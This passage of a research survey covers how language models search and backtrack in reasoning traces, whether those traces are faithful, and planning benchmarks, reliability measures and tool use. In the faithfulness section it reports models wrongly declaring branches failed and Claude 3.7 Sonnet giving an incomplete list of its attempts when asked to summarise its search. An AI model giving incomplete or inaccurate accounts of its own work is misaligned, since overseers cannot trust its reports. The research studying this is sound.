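The models with matching traces also produced correct plans after faulty searches. On Searchformer-style mazes, 81.1% of their correct plans had a valid trace. After GRPO, accuracy was much higher, but that share had dropped to 43.4%. The reward depended on the plan, so GRPO did not directly reward keeping the trace valid. One illegal entry among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid, so an invalid trace may still contain most of a useful search. This doesn't apply to the mismatched traces, which have no connection to the maze.

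With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy fell as shuffling increased the share of mismatched traces, then recovered as nearly all of them became mismatched. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to ignore the content of the traces if it is never useful, but a mixture of matched and mismatched traces makes that harder.

The experiment shows that a large gain from training on traces doesn't prove that the model has learned the search those traces describe. With mismatched traces, the model must compute the path inside the network, since the text contains no information about the path. It is unclear why the irrelevant text helps so much. It may give the network more computation before it has to produce a plan. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it may act like extra prompt text that makes the problem more like the training examples.

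The experiment doesn't show that models trained on matching traces ignore them, because two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and one may use its text while the other doesn't. *Faithfulness* is whether the written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer. One could test it by changing an entry in a matching trace and checking whether the plan changes accordingly. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text need not have a meaning that people can interpret.

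Cai and colleagues' models scored 0% after a warm-up on chains written for other problems, so mismatched text isn't always harmless. The mismatch probably did less harm in the maze experiments because every example still ended with the right plan, so the model could learn to connect each maze with its solution.

### Backtracking without words

If a model can solve a maze while writing about a different one, some of its search may happen in its internal activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for such hidden search in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes anything. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give.

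Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and tracked which option it ranked highest over 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when the model ranked one option highest for at least three passes in a row, later ranked another highest for at least three, and ended on the second. When asked what starfish are, it first settled on "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

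The model backtracked in 32% of cases and ended on the right answer in 52% of those. Its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The 34% is probably a relative difference, which would put accuracy without backtracking at about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at about 18%, worse than guessing. Because the comparison is between different cases, it doesn't show that backtracking caused the higher accuracy.

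In 72% of backtracks, the model dropped the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, compared with a third if it had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. It also took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

The result shows that a model can revise a tentative answer without writing anything. But the options were in the question, so the model only had to choose among them. Searching a tree also requires generating new states and returning to old ones, which this experiment doesn't test.

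### An internal signal of being on track

A model that searches in text needs some basis for deciding when to turn back. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a candidate in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. For paragraphs written after the player had discovered the rule, they subtracted the model's average activations before the text satisfied the rule from its average activations afterward. The result is a direction in activation space, which they call the value axis.

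The direction was also useful outside the guessing game. On AIME problems, activations along it dropped just before the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually". Correct code tended to score higher along it than the same code with bugs or shuffled lines.

Jiang and colleagues then added the direction to the activations while the model worked, a method known as *steering*. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less and report more confidence in its answer. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. The signal therefore influences the decision to backtrack.

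But the signal tracks confidence, which can be misplaced. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word then scored higher on the value axis. Using it in variable names made the models write code with fewer explanatory comments, as steering towards high value had done. A model might likewise persist with a bad branch because something irrelevant raised its confidence. The experiments mainly cover one model and don't show that steering makes its answers more accurate.

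Nwadike and colleagues tested that last point with ChainSearch, their version of Countdown. For any state in ChainSearch, an exact check can establish whether the target is still reachable without backtracking. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations, to predict both this and whether the final answer would be correct.

Early in a trace, the probe could already predict the outcome from the model's activations well above chance. By the end, it ranked a random successful trace above a random failed one about 94% of the time. Some of the later improvement is unsurprising, because by then the model has usually found a solution or is running out of options.

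Steering along these directions did not make the model solve more problems. Nwadike and colleagues constructed the directions in three ways and applied them at many points in the network and the trace. In one of the best results with attention heads, five of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. In another test, three answers improved and seven got worse. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

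The steering changed how often the model backtracked and how long its traces were, so it wasn't simply too weak. A likely explanation is that a general push towards "on track" contains no information about which numbers to combine next. If so, the two studies are compatible, because confidence can determine whether a model turns back without helping it choose a better branch. However, ChainSearch's model has only 3 million parameters, and a larger model might respond differently.

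### What a reader can infer from a search trace

A search trace shows which text was in the model's context when it continued. That text can affect the answer, as deleting failed branches showed for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss-120B. The trace is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, and its statements need checking like any others.

A model may write that a branch has failed when it hasn't, and it seldom corrects the mistake. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B returned to about one in five of the good branches it had wrongly rejected in zebra puzzles and the Game of 24, and to 1.5% in planning tasks. Written checks are not much more reliable. In the Game of 24, the model caught 24% of the results that didn't follow on its first check, approved 32%, and never checked the other 44%. In zebra puzzles, it caught only 5% and approved 36%.

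A model's summary of its own search can also be incomplete. When Lu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list everything it had tried in a Game of 24 problem, it listed only a small part of its attempts.

A long trace can be a sign that a problem is unfamiliar, not necessarily that it is hard. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of their models' traces with the length of A*'s. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation was 0.98 on new mazes of that kind but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. When the start and goal were in open space with no maze between them, the same model solved only 5 of 100 problems and often wrote more than 32,000 tokens.

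The written steps are more likely to matter when the task is too long for the network to complete internally, as with the 196-step MD5 computation. Even then, a reader can only tell whether a particular step mattered by changing or deleting it and letting the model continue several times. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend having something other than the model verify the answer before trusting it. This check doesn't depend on the trace being faithful.

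## Comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, and transfer to other problems

Chain-of-thought prompting gets an existing model to reason step by step without further training. To show that search training does better, an experiment should compare the two methods on the same base model and problems, with the same token budget and several runs of each. Few studies do all of this. A survey of complex problem solving by Cai and colleagues lists matched-budget evaluation among the field's central open problems.

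Many studies don't compare trained search with prompting. Stream of Search, Self-Backtracking and Pyligent measure their gains mainly against models trained on gold paths. That comparison shows the value of including failures in the training text, but a gold-path model writes only a short solution, while a prompted general-purpose model may check and revise its work. Even a clear gain over prompting could come from something other than backtracking examples, since ASTRO's control had none and improved nearly as much as ASTRO.

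A test can also easily mix up the effects of prompting and training. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares the same models on 1,040 planning questions under several conditions. In one, the prompt contains examples with answers only. In another, the examples include worked reasoning, and the model also has its thinking mode on, which produces the long chains it learned in training. A difference between these two conditions could come from the examples or from the thinking mode. Testing worked examples with the thinking mode off would separate the two effects.

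### Average accuracy and reliability

A model with an average accuracy of 80% might always solve the same 80% of the problems, or it might solve each problem 80% of the time. Over eight runs, the first kind of model solves 80% of the problems all eight times, while the second does so for only about 17% (0.8⁸).

A model's pass^k is the share of problems it solves in all of k attempts, which makes it stricter than pass@k. A problem that the model solves with probability p contributes pᵏ to this average. The usual estimate of pᵏ from n recorded attempts, c of them correct, is C(c, k)/C(n, k). If a model's average accuracy is a, its pass^k can lie anywhere between aᵏ and a, so average accuracy alone is a poor predictor of pass^k.

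*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives results from eight runs per model on auditing tasks.

| Model | One run | All of 4 runs | All of 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 18% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 17% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average accuracy, but GLM-5.2 solves about a sixth of the tasks on every attempt, while Kimi K3 has no task that it solves on every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 87% of the tasks at least once, including 43% that it solves only sometimes and about 44% that it always solves.

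Rankings can change too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average accuracy but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. These pass^20 figures are somewhat generous because the estimate raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes and one failure still counts for 36%.

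Agreement between runs does not by itself show that an answer is correct. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, separates cases where every run gives the correct verdict from cases where every run gives the same wrong one. If a model makes the same error every time, more runs won't expose it.

### Whether reasoning training makes answers steadier

In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran models 48 times on a set of competition mathematics problems and estimated how often all 16 out of 16 answers would be correct. The table pairs each reasoning model with an ordinary model of the same family and size. The first column of figures is for a single answer, generated by always taking the most probable token.

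| Model | Single answer | All of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50.8% | 28.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 40.1% |

Both reasoning models are more reliable than their counterparts in absolute terms. R1 is also steadier relative to its accuracy, since its all-16 score is 86% of its single-answer score, compared with 64% for V3. The ratio is about 55% for both QwQ and the ordinary Qwen model, so QwQ is no steadier by this measure. On 45 harder problems from AIME 2024, QwQ's score fell from 44.4% to 8.1%.

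Liu, Liu and colleagues found that SFT alone brought no significant improvement. They say that backtracking and self-reflection make reasoning models steadier, but the pairs above can't confirm this, because the models differ in more than their use of backtracking.

Reasoning models aren't always more consistent than other models. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models 30 times on six kinds of task. Qwen3-235B Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 varied the most from run to run, by a wide margin. A separate comparison tested ten prompting and search strategies, all using GPT-4.1 Nano. Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts scored higher than chain-of-thought prompting (0.41 against 0.28) and varied about half as much, but cost roughly 30 times more. Depth-first Tree of Thoughts scored 0.09, less than asking for the answer directly.

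The same study shows that a single run is not a reliable way to compare methods. On one benchmark, the best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of paired runs. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, did not remove the variation.

### PlanBench and its successors

Common-sense tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or recalling what people usually do. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and Marquez, 2022) therefore bases its benchmark on the kinds of problems that planning researchers use, such as Blocksworld.

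In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's first reasoning models with ordinary ones on 600 Blocksworld problems, which had three to five blocks and took 2 to 16 steps. The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which solved 35.5%. If so, most of the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o comes from what OpenAI added, including extra computation, since the test didn't equalize the number of tokens the models used.

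The advantage shrank on longer problems. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. It was also poor at recognising problems that have no solution. Given 100 impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. A systematic search would have established that no plan exists by trying every state.

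Later models have surpassed these results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new and much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They did not let the models use tools, and they checked every plan with a program. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planner that won its track at the 2023 International Planning Competition.

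| System | All tasks solved (of 360) | Spanner (of 45) | Sokoban (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 45 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 45 | 15 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 30 | 22 |

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training for reasoning. But the results by domain suggest that search isn't the only reason the models succeed. They did best in domains such as Spanner, where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Sokoban, where mistakes can be irreversible, none of them matched the planner. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers from there, which requires no backtracking because it never reaches a dead end.

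*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) also examined plan length. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some Blocksworld problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while two conventional planners, limited to 60 seconds, failed on those with about 25 or more. These problems split into independent parts: find the tower that contains the next goal block, clear the blocks above it, and move it. Finding the right tower is the same hard choice as in the path-star graph, but here the model can work it out in text before answering.

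When Bohnet and colleagues placed two goal blocks in each tower, so that the parts were no longer independent, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved in the fewest possible steps fell from 21% to 10%. Many of its successful plans in the original version must also have been longer than necessary, since it solved about 58% of those problems but only 21% in the fewest steps. The paper nevertheless describes those plans as strictly optimal.

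### Three levels of difficulty

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, come closest to a matched comparison. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which share the same underlying model. They compared pass@k at equal numbers of tokens, so the non-thinking models could make more attempts.

On MATH-500, the thinking and non-thinking models scored about the same. The thinking models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025. This could mean that trained reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that the models had seen fewer of the newer problems in training. People scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, so the newer test may not be harder.

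Shojaee and colleagues controlled difficulty by using four puzzles that they could make larger step by step: Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. They found three patterns.

| Difficulty | Accuracy | Typical course of the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Non-thinking models do as well or better, with fewer tokens | A correct solution comes early, then the model explores wrong ones |
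| Medium | Thinking models do better | Wrong attempts come first, and a correct solution later |
| High | Both kinds fall to zero | The model fixes on an early wrong solution |

Search can do harm on low-difficulty problems. In Tower of Hanoi with up to four disks, Claude's proposed solutions tended to become less accurate as its thinking went on. Once a model has a correct solution, further search can't improve the answer, but it can lead the model to replace that solution with a wrong one. Qwen3-8B likewise abandoned correct solutions in the Game of 24.

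The thinking models also reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, up to about the point where accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point they wrote less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned to solve problems in a general way.

### Replies to the puzzle experiments

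The first objection, from Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is that the experiment counted impossible puzzles as failures. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted their analysis to smaller cases and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, although the three-pair puzzle needs only 11 moves.

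Lawsen also argues that the models stopped writing because the answers were too long. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens, so a list for 15 disks would need roughly 330,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This suggests that they knew the method, at least for this famous puzzle, but the trial was too small for firm conclusions. Output length can't explain the failures at eight disks, because that solution takes only 255 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move came at around move 40.

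In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks and often moved back and forth without making an illegal move.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle takes up to 200 moves but has many workable paths, while the small ones have very few among many dead ends. The number of workable paths is therefore a better measure of difficulty than the number of moves when testing search.

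Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for failures on long, repetitive tasks such as Tower of Hanoi. They propose that small errors in the model's attention build up until one of them changes a token. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly go. For q = 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

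1 − exp(−1/(r c²)).

With r = 0.001, accuracy is above 99.9% at length 10, 92% at length 20, 46% at length 40 and 14% at length 80. The same process operates at every length, even though the drop looks like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts and three models, including DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. The familiar formula, which assumes independent errors at each step, did not fit well.

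Tower of Hanoi is a weak test of search because a known rule determines each move. A solver never has to explore, and its failures mostly reflect errors in carrying out the rule. The experiments do show that long thinking doesn't reliably fix such errors.

### The newest models

Some puzzles remain hard for 2026 models. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about topological relations such as enclosure, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score on planning tasks, at 49.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.2%. Even on the easy level, GPT-6 Astra scored only 81.9%, while people scored 99.9%.

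These scores can't show how much search training contributes. A new model usually differs from the last in its pretraining data, its size, the problems used in reinforcement learning and how long it reasons, and developers rarely publish experiments that change only one of these. Many products also give the model tools, which can affect scores more than anything in the chain of thought.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) measured how tools affect circuit reconstruction. The model receives the first g terms of a logic circuit and 32 rows of data, and has to find the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

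| Known terms (g) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Both models would appear excellent at this task if a test allowed code, but nearly useless at depth if it didn't. Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures at g = 255 were server errors.

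The same study makes a closer comparison of trained reasoning with ordinary answering, using the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-30B. Without tools, the Thinking version did much better on shallow circuits, but its accuracy fell almost to chance by g = 31.

Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of code came from the chance to revise. They let the Thinking version solve one step with code, then disabled code execution and asked for the next step. The model was right only 0.4% of the time, even though it could still see its working program and revise its answer three times.

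### Transfer to other problems

The mildest form of transfer is to the same problem under different names. PlanBench includes Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones. The problems are otherwise identical, but o1-preview's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 52.8%, and to 37.3% when the new names were random strings. No ordinary language model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

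Corrêa and colleagues did the same with their 360 tasks. The number solved fell from 20 to 0 for GPT-4.1, from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini, the newest model, depended least on familiar names. In four of the eight domains, its reasoning often identified the original puzzle from its structure, so past exposure may still have helped. In the other four it never did, yet Gemini solved only seven fewer tasks.

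*Beyond Compression* (2026) tested whether models could still solve mathematics problems after they were reworded. Each problem had three paraphrases, and the model attempted each paraphrase 16 times. Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases at least once for 26% of problems as a base model, 58% after SFT and 84% as the final model. Reinforcement learning did not bring the same benefit to another model. It seemed to raise that model's single-attempt accuracy without making it more consistent across paraphrases.

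Search habits can also transfer between subjects. They transferred from mathematical texts to Countdown in Gandhi and colleagues' pretraining experiment, and from mathematics to science questions with Satori.

Neither experiment tests transfer from puzzles to mathematics or code, which would matter most to developers. Puzzles are so easy to generate and check that even a modest gain from training on them would be valuable. A convincing test would train one copy of a model on puzzles that require backtracking and another on puzzles that don't, for the same number of steps. Without this comparison, a higher mathematics score could mean only that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use the right answer format or to write longer chains.

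Long reasoning may also work poorly for some subjects. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. Wrong answers clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the hardest of three benchmarks. The study attributes these errors to the long reasoning itself, but hard questions could cause both the length and the errors.
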